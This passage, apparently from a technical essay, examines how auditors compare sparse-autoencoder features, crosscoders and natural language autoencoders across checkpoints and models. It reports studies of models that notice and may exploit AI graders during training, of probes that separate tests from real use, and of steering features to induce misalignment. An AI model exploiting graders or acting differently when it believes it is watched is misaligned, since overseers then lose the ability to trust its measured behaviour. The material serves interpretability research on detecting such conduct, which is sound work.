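Suppose the activation lists in the invented example have a 10% larger norm in the late checkpoint, and every feature's activation scales with the norm. Dividing the late means by 1.10 removes this growth. The last column instead shows each mean divided by the feature's maximum in the same checkpoint. This method assumes that each maximum grew by the same factor as the mean.

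| Feature | Raw change | Late mean ÷ 1.10 | Change after norm correction | Change after dividing by each checkpoint's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (formatting) | +0.80 | 8.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B (fictional content) | +0.50 | 1.36 | +0.36 | 0 |
| C (concealment) | +0.04 | 0.045 | +0.035 | 0 |
| D (refusal) | +0.40 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

B now leads, and A and D haven't changed relative to the model's overall activity. The norm correction uses one divisor for all features, so growth in a single feature remains visible. Dividing by separate maximums hides all growth, including C's fivefold rise.

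An auditor can apply the norm correction without noticing. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, multiplies the SAEs' inputs by a constant that gives them a typical length of √D, then folds that constant into the SAEs after training. A's change is +0.80 if the auditor keeps the constant from the early checkpoint, but zero if the software recalculates it for the late one. Two auditors comparing the same checkpoints could therefore disagree about whether A changed.

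Dividing the scores afterwards is only approximate because of the offset cᵢ. If eᵢ · x is 5.0 and the offset is −2.0, the activation is 3.0. A list that is 10% longer gives 5.5 − 2.0 = 3.5, a rise of 17%. The effect is much larger near the point where the feature switches on. If eᵢ · x is only 2.6% larger than the amount the offset subtracts, a 10% longer list makes the activation five times as large. C's fivefold rise could in principle come entirely from longer lists. Rescaling the late lists before passing them to the SAE avoids this error.

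The auditor also has to decide which tokens to use when measuring the norm. Suppose 1% of tokens have lists of length 1,000 and the rest have length 64. If only the long lists grow, to 1,700, the mean length rises by about 10% although 99% of tokens are unchanged. The median would be a safer basis for the correction.

Whether to report the raw or the corrected change depends on the case. Most current language models rescale the list to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a uniform 10% increase makes little difference to what the layer receives. This favours the corrected change. But under the correction, strong growth in one large component makes every other feature seem to shrink, much as if each were a share of a total. Reporting the corrected change together with the factor of 1.10 lets readers recover the raw one.

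### Evidence that norms and directions move

Minder and colleagues observed larger activation norms in Gemma 2 2B's chat model than in its base model. This shifted their whole distribution of relative norm differences towards the chat model, including the features both models share. At a score of 0.6, their upper limit for a shared feature, the chat vector is 25% longer than the base vector. If fine-tuning had lengthened all the chat vectors by more than 25%, no equally represented feature would have counted as shared.

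Researchers can remove such a shift when they train a crosscoder. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders whose outputs used either one scale for both models or a separate scale for each. An overall difference in norm between the models appears in the decoder lengths with a shared scale but not with separate scales. A relative norm difference is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which scaling they used.

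Feature directions also change during training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed features through the pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small open model with 154 public checkpoints. The team trained a series of SAEs, initializing each from the previous one so that features kept their numbers, and compared each decoder vector with its final version. Most vectors rotated substantially, and many kept rotating after the feature's meaning had settled. Some features changed meaning but kept the same number, so an auditor can't assume that a label from one checkpoint is right for another.

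Pretraining is an extreme case because it starts from random weights. Fine-tuning probably turns most directions much less. Each SAE was also trained further, which could account for some of the movement. Xu and colleagues concluded from additional experiments that their method alone didn't explain the convergence.

Another approach is to train one dictionary on all the checkpoints, so that each feature keeps the same index while its vector and the tokens on which it is active can change. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for every next token. Each token has one set of feature strengths shared by all checkpoints, and each feature has a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint. A feature counts as active on a token at a given checkpoint only if its strength on that token, multiplied by the length of its decoder vector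 at that checkpoint, exceeds a threshold. As in an ordinary SAE, each feature's scale is arbitrary, so only the shape of its decoder-length curve across checkpoints is meaningful, not the height.

### How well a dictionary transfers

To test whether SAEs for a base model also work after fine-tuning, He and colleagues ran 64 of their SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4,000 chat histories. They measured how many features were active and how much worse the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. Neither measure became significantly worse, except at the last layer.

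At layer 15, one SAE increased the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the tuned one. He et al. suggest that the chat tasks are more robust to the errors the SAE introduces, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE fits the tuned model better.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post, found that SAEs transferred poorly between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights were unusually different. In other models, the SAEs failed on activations with extremely large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total but greatly increased the average error and the average number of active features. An auditor should therefore check whether a poor average reflects the whole text or a few unusual tokens.

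A result in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) seems more worrying. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and applied the same SAEs to the model before and after. The raw activation vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with their original versions, but after training on logical inference, the similarity between the SAE activation vectors fell to 0.557 at a late layer. Chopra interprets this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites particular features while leaving the raw activations almost unchanged.

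But a cosine of 0.96 reflects a larger change than it appears to. If two activation vectors of equal length have that cosine, their difference is 28% as long as either one. Activation vectors also often share a large component, which keeps the raw cosine high. If 90% of the squared length came from a component that fine-tuning didn't change, the cosine for the rest would be (0.96 − 0.90) ÷ 0.10 = 0.60, close to the figure for the SAE activations. A null comparison would change the activations by the same amount in random directions and measure how far the SAE cosine falls. Chopra's method doesn't include one, so the result doesn't establish that fine-tuning targeted particular features.

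### What stable error and sparsity guarantee

If an SAE has the same reconstruction error and sparsity on two checkpoints, it explains about as much of the later model as of the earlier one, with about as many features. This rules out a general failure of the dictionary and makes it unlikely that much of the model's activity has moved to directions the SAE can't represent.

Passing both checks guarantees very little about any one feature. C, the only feature for concealment, has a largest activation of 0.25, which contributes 0.0625 to the squared length of the reconstruction. A typical list of length 64 has a squared length of 4,096. If C stopped working entirely, the unexplained share at its strongest token would rise by only about 0.0015 percentage points, and the average number of active features would fall by less than one. The auditor would not see the loss in either check.

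The checks can also miss new concepts. If training creates a weak direction that no feature represents, that direction becomes part of the large amount of activity the SAE already leaves unexplained. An auditor therefore needs to check individual features, for example by reading the texts that activate a feature most in each checkpoint. The latent scaling method can also show whether a feature's direction remains in the activity the SAE failed to reconstruct.

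### Matching features between separate models

Two models with different architectures rarely have a common unit. An activation of 3.0 may be large in a model whose vectors have length 20 and small in one whose vectors have length 200. Dividing by the typical length helps, but the number of dimensions matters too. An activation equal to 5% of the vector's length is about three times what a random direction would typically give in 4,096 dimensions, but only about 1.6 times in 1,024 dimensions. The models may also process the same concept at different depths, so layer 13 in one may not correspond to layer 13 in the other.

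Before comparing strengths, the auditor has to decide which features correspond. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same texts through two models and recorded every feature's activation at every token. They then paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so they compared models from the same family, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

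Correlation doesn't depend on units, so researchers can use it to match features without a shared scale. For the same reason, even a perfect correlation doesn't show which of the two features is stronger.

The procedure also finds a best match for every active feature, even if the other model has no real counterpart. False matches are a particular risk for rare features. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, whose SAEs have 32,768 features each. If every feature were active on three randomly chosen tokens, each would share one token by chance with about ten features in the other model, with a correlation of about 0.33. Safety-relevant features are often rare, so an auditor would need much more text, or text chosen to activate them, before trusting their matches.

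Several features in one model can also have the same best match in the other. A small dictionary may have one feature for deception where a larger one has separate features for lying, fraud and bluffing. Comparing the general feature with one of these three would make the model with the smaller dictionary seem to respond to deception more often, only because its feature covers more.

Lan and colleagues removed many of these duplicate matches, as well as features for punctuation and other tokens without a clear concept, which raised the similarity scores. They then compared the geometry of the matched features with that of random pairings. For almost all pairs of layers after the first, the similarity was well above chance. This is good evidence that the feature spaces share structure, but it doesn't validate individual pairs. They also found that different SAEs don't consistently learn the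 same features, so a feature may lack a match because of the SAE rather than the model.

### Putting two models in a shared space

Researchers can also learn a translation between two models' activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps, which multiply a list of activations by a matrix and add a fixed vector, to move an SAE's weights from a small model to a larger one. Such a map converts between the models' units, but if researchers fit it by minimizing squared error, it shrinks whatever it predicts poorly. If it explains a quarter of the variance along some direction, its predictions have only half the standard deviation of the real activations, so a concept could look weaker because it was hard to translate.

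*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) extends the idea to several models. Each model has its own adapters into and out of one shared space, and a single SAE with 32,768 features describes that space. The SAE leaves 13.2–14.5% of the variance unexplained for the four models used to build the space and 10.6% for a fifth, OLMo. These figures have a common unit because they are all measured in the shared space. But OLMo's error may be lower only because its adapter passes on less detail, so it doesn't show that the SAE describes OLMo better.

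The study also compared which inputs activated each feature most in different models. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap (inputs in both sets divided by inputs in either) was 0.569, so about 73% of the top inputs were the same if the sets were of equal size. A shared feature number is therefore a reasonable starting point for a comparison, but it doesn't ensure that the feature does the same job in both models.

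### Crosscoders across architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they first matched tokens that covered the same passages. They then trained the crosscoders on 100 million matched pairs of activations, using the design that reserves some features for each model.

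To check that the crosscoder had aligned the two models, the researchers took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the shared features closest to it, and built a corresponding vector from those features' decoder vectors in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this vector produced similar sycophantic behaviour. The original vector's cosine similarity with its closest crosscoder feature was only 0.38, so they hadn't simply copied one existing feature.

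The comparison found several differences that affected behaviour:

| Model | Feature reserved for it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More or less official propaganda and censorship |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | More assertions of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More or fewer copyright refusals, even for a sandwich recipe |

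The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The copyright feature is the strongest example of discovery, because the researchers hadn't known about that difference. However, most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers recommend using the method to find candidates, which auditors should then test.

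The test for exclusivity used a separate linear map between the models to translate a feature's vector from one to the other. Each model was then steered with its own version of the vector, and a language model rated how similar the resulting behaviours were. A feature got the top exclusivity score of 5 if the behaviours were completely different. The score doesn't depend on the crosscoder's decoder lengths, but a bad translation also produces a high score. Comparing crosscoder designs is more informative than any single score, because both were tested with the same map. More of the reserved features scored 5 than of the 500 features with the most extreme decoder lengths in a standard crosscoder.

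The results also depended on how the researchers trained the crosscoder. Across five training runs with different random seeds or numbers of reserved features, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. A feature's absence from one run's list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

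Jiralerspong and Bricken also distinguish a representation from a concept. If a Communist Party feature is found only in Qwen, then Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still know those positions. An auditor who wants to know which model has more of some concept needs a different measurement.

### Comparisons that need no shared unit

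Some scores can be compared between models without converting activations into a common unit. Each has its own weakness.

| Comparison | Why it needs no shared unit | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of a feature's late mean to its early mean | The unit cancels | Norm growth and small denominators |
| Share of tokens on which a feature is active | It is a count | How many features each SAE allows at a token |
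| Chance that a test transcript scores higher than an ordinary one | It depends only on order | Different ordinary transcripts for each model |
| Distance from a reference mean, in standard deviations | Each model supplies its own unit | A reference set with unusually little variation |
| Share of transcripts that show a concept | It is a count | Errors in detecting the concept |

If one TopK SAE keeps 50 features per token and another of the same size keeps 100, the average feature in the second is active twice as often, even if both SAEs describe the same model.

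Removing the unit also doesn't ensure that two scores measure the same thing. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes, with text descriptions of activations, and by asking the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test. All three measures separated tests from real use, but they correlated only weakly across transcripts. On test scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probe scores were about the same as in real use, while the other two measures were much higher. An auditor who used probes on one model and text descriptions on another could easily mistake a disagreement between the methods for a difference between the models.

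### Grader awareness as a rate

The same card includes a measurement over training that doesn't rely on feature activations. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model recognised, without saying so, that its work would be graded. The researchers studied this "grader awareness" in coding tasks used for training, which they divided by how easily a model could get a higher reward by exploiting an AI grader.

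They used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA turns an activation list into a short text description, and training rewards descriptions from which the original list can be rebuilt. The measurement had three steps:

1. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each transcript, and the NLA described the activations at each one.
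2. A judge marked the descriptions that showed awareness of a grader.
3. Claude read those descriptions with their context and a summary of the transcript. It decided whether the transcript showed unstated awareness, and whether the model was merely noting that a grader existed or trying to exploit it.

The result is a share of transcripts, which means the same thing for every checkpoint if the procedure works equally well on all of them. In the high-risk tasks, both kinds of awareness became more common over training, and the harmless kind increased more. A separate monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions also flagged more transcripts over time, though far fewer than the NLA did. Anthropic made these measurements on a different version of the model and isn't confident that the trend applies fully to the final Mythos 5.

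As a check, the researchers built vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one in which the assistant writes code and one in which it writes code that will be graded. They subtracted the mean of all collected activations from the activations at the same 50 tokens, then calculated each token's cosine with the vectors. Subtracting the mean removes the large common component that can dominate a raw cosine. The cosines were higher in the high-risk tasks than in the low-risk ones and, within the high-risk tasks, higher in transcripts that the NLA procedure had flagged.

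This supports the NLA's distinction between tasks and between transcripts. It is less direct evidence for the published trend, which relies on the NLA and the reasoning monitor. Extending the cosines to checkpoints would also require care, because subtracting each checkpoint's own mean would hide a general rise in grader awareness.

Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and couldn't. The researchers suggest that the SAEs may have no suitable features, or that their procedure for interpreting features may be inadequate. If the SAEs had no suitable features, no ranking of their features on any scale could have revealed the trend. If the interpretation procedure was inadequate, a relevant feature might have ranked near the top with a label that didn't show its importance.

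Steering against grader-awareness vectors made the model less likely to show off its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions, and it lowered the model's reward. The steering mostly changed how the model presented its work, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

### The error rates that a rate needs

A measured rate depends on how often the method detects real cases, called its sensitivity, and how often it flags transcripts without the concept, called its false positive rate:

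measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Three very different changes can therefore produce almost the same trend. The numbers here are invented.

| What changed in training | True rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness doubled | 5% → 10% | 80% | 5% | 8.8% → 12.5% |
| The method detected more real cases | 10% | 40% → 80% | 5% | 8.5% → 12.5% |
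| False alarms became more common | 5% | 80% | 5% → 9% | 8.8% → 12.6% |

Anthropic's card gives no error rates for the NLA measurement, so a reader can't convert its figures into true rates. Error rates could also change between checkpoints. For example, an NLA trained on a late checkpoint might describe early activations less accurately, and SAEs have the same problem.

False positives matter most when the true rate is low. If sensitivity is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%, a behaviour present in 1% of transcripts would have a measured rate of 5.8%, and only about one flag in seven would be correct. This is a particular concern for exploitative awareness, which was rarer than the harmless kind.

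Sampling 50 tokens affects sensitivity too. If awareness shows at only some of a transcript's tokens, the sample may miss it.

| Share of tokens that show awareness | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 5% | 92% |

The share of flagged transcripts could therefore rise from 39% to 64% because awareness had spread from 1% to 2% of the tokens in each transcript, without appearing in any new transcripts. Similarly, if the NLA wrongly described 1% of tokens as showing awareness, 39% of unaffected transcripts would have at least one false description, and the second judge would have to reject them.

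Such mistakes are a real possibility. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post, tested NLAs on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. The researchers started one NLA's training with deliberately implausible descriptions, such as claiming that a baking recipe was about dogs. That NLA rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that an NLA's descriptions are correct, just as it does not guarantee that an SAE's labels are. The result may not carry over to Anthropic's much larger models, but it is a reason to test the error rates directly.

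Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of real internal use. If the procedure was the same, the false positive rate on those transcripts can't be higher than the rate at which they were flagged. The false positive rate could still be higher on training tasks, which contain more language about tests and scoring.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a list of transcripts in which the model was certainly aware of a grader. Researchers could approximate one by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model about a grader, then running them at every checkpoint. This would measure how well the method detects awareness caused by the prompt, which may be easier to find than awareness that arises on its own. They would also need enough transcripts, because with 1,000 at each checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 12% is only about one and a half times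 its standard error and could easily be chance.

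## Is raw magnitude a better guide?

Ranking features by raw activation uses information about strength that shares, ranks and ratios discard, but a feature with a larger activation doesn't always have more influence on the model. When decoder vectors have length 1, a feature's raw activation is the length of its contribution to the residual stream. However, most language models rescale the stream before each layer uses it, and contributions of equal length in different directions can have very different effects on the output.

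### What normalization does to length

Each layer of a language model consists of sublayers, usually one for attention and one made of neurons. Most recent models apply a step called RMSNorm to a copy of the activation list before each sublayer uses it:

RMSNorm(x) = √D · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

Here ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the list x, D is its number of entries, g is a list of learned multipliers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Doubling every entry of x also doubles ‖x‖, so the result stays the same. Each sublayer therefore receives the direction of x but not its length.

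Suppose feature B contributes 3.0 to a list of length 64 at one token and to a list of length 640 at another. With D = 4,096, √D is 64. Ignoring g, B's contribution to the next sublayer's input has length 3.0 at the first token and 0.3 at the second, although its raw activation is the same at both tokens.

This affects how features rank when an auditor averages over tokens, but not at a single token, where RMSNorm divides all their contributions by the same number. In the invented example, suppose A is active only on line breaks and other markup, where the lists have length 640, and the other features only on tokens with lists of length 64.

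| Feature | Raw change | Length of list | Change as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (fictional content) | +0.50 | 64 | 0.78% |
| D (refusal) | +0.40 | 64 | 0.63% |
| A (formatting) | +0.80 | 640 | 0.13% |
| C (concealment) | +0.04 | 64 | 0.06% |

A falls from first place to third, even though all four scores still share a unit.

Even with RMSNorm, a list's length can affect what later layers receive, because each sublayer adds its result to the original list, not to the rescaled copy. The same addition changes the direction of a long list less than that of a short one.

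### An SAE that scores direction

An ordinary SAE's encoder score grows in proportion to the length of the activation list. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested a score that can depend less on length:

sᵢ(x) = k · ‖x − b‖ᵃ · cos θᵢ + cᵢ

As before, b is the decoder's fixed starting point and cᵢ is the feature's offset. θᵢ is the angle between x − b and the feature's encoder weights. The scale k and the exponent a are both learned. At a = 1 the score is proportional to length, as in an ordinary SAE, and at a = 0 it depends only on direction.

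The main experiment used layer 18 of the open model Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and 500 million tokens of training text. The exponent started at 0 and settled at about 0.26. At that value, a list ten times as long gets a score only 1.8 times as high, before adding the offset. In a second version, each feature had its own exponent, and these averaged 0.08, with none above 0.5.

Because the exponents started at zero in training, their low values are weaker evidence than if they had started at 1 and fallen. They may also still have been rising. At layer 27, the average per-feature exponent was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million.

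The researchers then measured how accurately a single feature could classify text, for example by language, topic or the profession of the person described. The table gives averages over eight datasets and three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 77.0% | 0.667 |
| One shared exponent | 76.9% | 0.808 |
| An exponent for each feature | 77.1% | 0.813 |

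The new scores improved accuracy by about 14 percentage points without making the reconstruction worse, but individual features didn't become easier to explain. In all three SAEs, a language model could describe only 19–21% of the tested features well enough to predict when they were active.

To find the source of the improvement, Naihin and Stambler matched features in the ordinary SAE with features in the per-feature SAE that had similar activations and decoder vectors. They found matches for 8,661 of the ordinary SAE's features but not for the other 55,789. Those unmatched features were active 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest lists as on the quarter with the shortest, compared with 4.7 times for the per-feature SAE's unmatched features. When they used only matched features from both SAEs, the gap in accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0.

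The researchers concluded that the ordinary SAE uses most of its dictionary to detect length and fails to learn many content features, but it may have learned more of them than the matching suggests. In a shorter experiment with 50 million training tokens, they kept an ordinary SAE's weights and recalculated its activations with the new score. Accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with that score. The reverse swap lowered accuracy from 0.766 to 0.698. The ordinary dictionary therefore seems to have contained useful directions whose activations became poor classifiers when multiplied by length. Changing the score after training isn't a complete remedy, because it reduced the variance explained from 71% to 60%.

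The new score also did better in a removal test. The researchers removed the 500 features most useful for classifying a concept and measured the effect on that concept and on others. The effect on the target concept was similar in the two SAEs, but the effect on other concepts was about 18 times as large in the ordinary one.

The paper also reports that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals on the quarter of tokens with the longest lists. This is hard to reconcile with the table's figure of 77% of variance explained, because errors that large on a quarter of all tokens would far exceed the total variance. The two figures probably come from different tokens or different calculations.

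The improvement varied by model. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B. In shorter training runs on three Qwen3 models, it averaged 5.3 points for the 1.7B model, 11.7 for the 4B model and 9.2 for the 8B model.

### Where length carries information

Naihin and Stambler also compared direction and length without using an SAE. They took random pairs of tokens and swapped either the directions or the lengths of their activation vectors. Swapping directions changed the model's output probabilities 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence.

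This ratio exaggerates the difference. Swapping directions replaces almost everything the model has computed about a token, while swapping lengths may change little because two random tokens may have lists of similar length. Another test compared giving a list a random direction with multiplying its length by a factor between 0.5 and 5. The random direction had 2.2 times as much effect at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27, but large changes in length still clearly affected the output.

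Length also seems to help in recognising sentiment. When classifying product reviews as positive or negative, the ordinary SAE reached an accuracy of 0.915. The version with an exponent for each feature reached 0.880, and the version with one shared exponent, which used more of the length, reached 0.924. A fourth design, which removed length from the activations completely, reached only 0.795. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the fourth design's low accuracy suggests that length carries some information about sentiment.

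Length is also more useful at some depths than at others. The researchers removed one feature direction at a time, measured how much the output changed at different tokens, and checked whether the cosine alone predicted that change better than the cosine multiplied by length. In Qwen3-8B, it did for about 44% of features at layer 9 and 78% at layer 27. Part of the cosine's advantage came from comparing tokens with very different lengths. Among tokens of similar length, it did better for only 40–70% of features.

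The trend reversed in Pythia-2.8B, where the cosine did better for all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. This model uses LayerNorm, an older step that subtracts the average entry before rescaling the list. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the subtraction preserves some information about length. But doubling every entry leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged too, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

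### Rankings from the weights alone

Some researchers rank features without using any text, which avoids differences between tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* multiplies each decoder vector by the weights of the attention heads in the next layer. The scores estimate how a feature affects a token's query, which influences which tokens it attends to, and its key, which influences how much later tokens attend to it.

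Normalization is difficult to include in this calculation because RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole activation vector, which depends on the text. The paper instead normalizes each decoder vector separately. To test whether this approximation preserves the order of features, it compares the scores with unnormalized ones for 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B. This comparison gives the rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 mentioned earlier.

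The result supports using either version of the weight-based score, since both give nearly the same order. It doesn't show that either order matches the order in a running model, where a feature's contribution also depends on its activation and the length of the list.

The same paper tests some features by removing them from running models. It selects features whose decoder vectors promote a group of related words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". It pairs each one with a feature that promotes no such group, has a decoder vector of nearly the same length and is active at the same token. Removing the selected features changed the model's score for their top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing the paired features changed that word's score by 0.02 to 0.13.

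The pairs match in decoder length but not in activation, so this is not strong evidence that contributions of equal length have unequal effects. The researchers tested each selected feature at the token where it was most active, while its partner only had to be active there, so the selected feature may have made a much longer contribution. A fairer test of length would match the pairs on activation times decoder length.

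### Cosine and activation change

Studies of emergent misalignment have ranked features both by size and by direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues ranked them by the increase in mean activation. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and subtracted each original model's mean activations from those of its fine-tuned version. They then ranked features by the cosine between this difference, δ, and each feature's decoder vector.

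If every decoder vector has length 1, ranking by cosine gives the same order as ranking by how far the mean moved along each feature's direction. The ranking can still differ from one based on activation change, because the cosine doesn't depend on whether a feature is ever active. Suppose the mean moves exactly along B's direction, and another feature's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.6 with B's. The other feature then scores 0.6, even if its activation is zero at every token in both models.

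The two studies also used different tokens. Arditi and Chen measured at the last token before the model's answer, on medical questions like those in the training data. Wang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of 44 unrelated prompts. A disagreement between the two lists could therefore come from the text rather than the score.

The ten Llama features that Arditi and Chen highlight had cosines with δ between 0.079 and 0.134. These are well above the typical value for random directions, but even the feature with the largest cosine accounts for only 1.8% of δ's squared length. The ranking was fairly stable when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. Of the top 200 features, 145 appeared in all three lists for Llama and 158 for Qwen.

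Vetter and colleagues later ranked features by activation change using the same SAEs for Llama and Qwen. They found four Llama features that caused misalignment when used for steering, three of which Arditi and Chen had also reported. One Qwen feature appeared in both studies. This suggests that either score can be used to find relevant features, but both teams also read the labels and favoured features that sounded harmful, which would increase the overlap.

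Neither study shows that a higher position means a stronger effect. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank by activation change and how well it worked for steering. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o ranked tenth. However, these comparisons included only features near the top of a long list. A ranking can help narrow 131,000 features to 200 without helping to order those 200.

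Labels gave Vetter and colleagues useful information that the ranking didn't. They steered with 50 random features from each model's top 200 and recorded the highest misalignment rate each one produced while the answers stayed mostly coherent. These rates averaged 0.06% for both Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% for Qwen. The features they had selected by label averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%, but only about 20% of those features caused misalignment.

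### Output effect as a scale

An auditor who wants to know what a feature does to a model's behaviour can measure it directly. One method is to remove the feature and record how the probability p of some output changes:

effect = log p(with the feature) − log p(without it)

On a natural-log probability scale, an effect of 0.69 means that the feature doubles the probability. The auditor can also measure the change in how often a behaviour occurs, in percentage points. Neither scale depends on how the SAE divides a feature's contribution between its encoder and decoder.

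Removing a feature (ablation) measures what it contributes at its current strength, but can underestimate its importance if other features serve the same function. Arditi and Chen removed ten features together from each misaligned model. Misaligned answers became much less common but didn't disappear, so these features accounted for only part of the behaviour.

Steering measures the effect a feature would have at a strength the researcher chooses, called the dose. The choice of dose can change which feature ranks first. The table gives invented effects for the four features on the log-probability that the model begins a refusal, assuming each effect is proportional to the dose.

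| Feature | Effect of adding 1.0 | Effect of the raw change during training | Effect of adding the corpus maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (formatting) | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| B (fictional content) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| C (concealment) | 2.00 | 0.080 | 0.5 |
| D (refusal) | 0.30 | 0.120 | 6.0 |

C has the largest effect when every feature gets a dose of 1.0, but that is four times C's highest activation in the corpus. D has the largest effect at the dose that training added, although A's activation rose twice as much. An auditor who wants to explain what training changed should measure effects at the dose from training and not extrapolate from a stronger intervention, because real effects are rarely proportional over such a wide range.

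Published experiments often use a different steering strength for each feature. Wang and colleagues first steered with 1,000 candidates at one fixed strength, then adjusted the strength for each feature while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Vetter and colleagues used the same limit. Their best feature, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The 62% figure measures how much misalignment the feature can cause before too many answers become incoherent, not how much it contributed to the effect of fine-tuning.

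The ranking also depends on the direction of steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that Vetter and colleagues found best at causing misalignment didn't reliably remove it from misaligned models when steered the opposite way.

The choice of prompts and outputs also matters. The 62% figure comes from eight questions with 30 answers each. More answers to the same questions would reduce random error, but a different set of questions could give a very different rate. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, too, the effects of steering varied greatly between sets of scenarios. Arditi and Chen screened features with 32 two-option questions and measured changes in the probability of the misaligned option. They acknowledge that a feature could score well just by making the model prefer the letter A.

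### Interpretability and steering

Testing every feature this way takes a lot of compute, so auditors might hope that features with clear explanations also have strong effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on whole SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each tested feature and predict which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had another judge rate how well the steered model's answers expressed the concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

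Interpretability was a weak guide to steering performance. The two measures had a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the average log-probability of the model's most likely next words. On a scale from 0 to 2, this selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. The measure also doesn't distinguish useful changes in the output from disruptive ones, so auditors can use it to shorten a list of features but still need to test the behaviour.

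After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was about −0.07, which the researchers interpret as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness. But this correlation used each SAE's percentage improvement over its original score instead of the steering score itself. An SAE that rises from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that rises from 0.20 to 0.45 improves by only 125%, although its score rises more. If the more interpretable SAEs started with higher scores, as the first correlation suggests, their percentage improvements would tend to be smaller even if those SAEs were still better for steering.

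## What must an audit report for others to compare its rankings?

The right scale for a ranking depends on what the auditor wants to claim. A relative score, such as feature C's large movement within its own range, is often enough for choosing which features to examine. The auditor needs a common unit to claim that one feature grew more than another, and a measured effect on the output to claim that a feature matters to the model's behaviour.

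Some claims depend only on the order of scores. In the summary of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. An auditor could support such a claim by reporting how often an evaluation transcript scores higher than a real one, whatever the unit. But an auditor can mislead readers by ranking features on one scale and wording the headline as if the ranking came from another.

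### A minimal record

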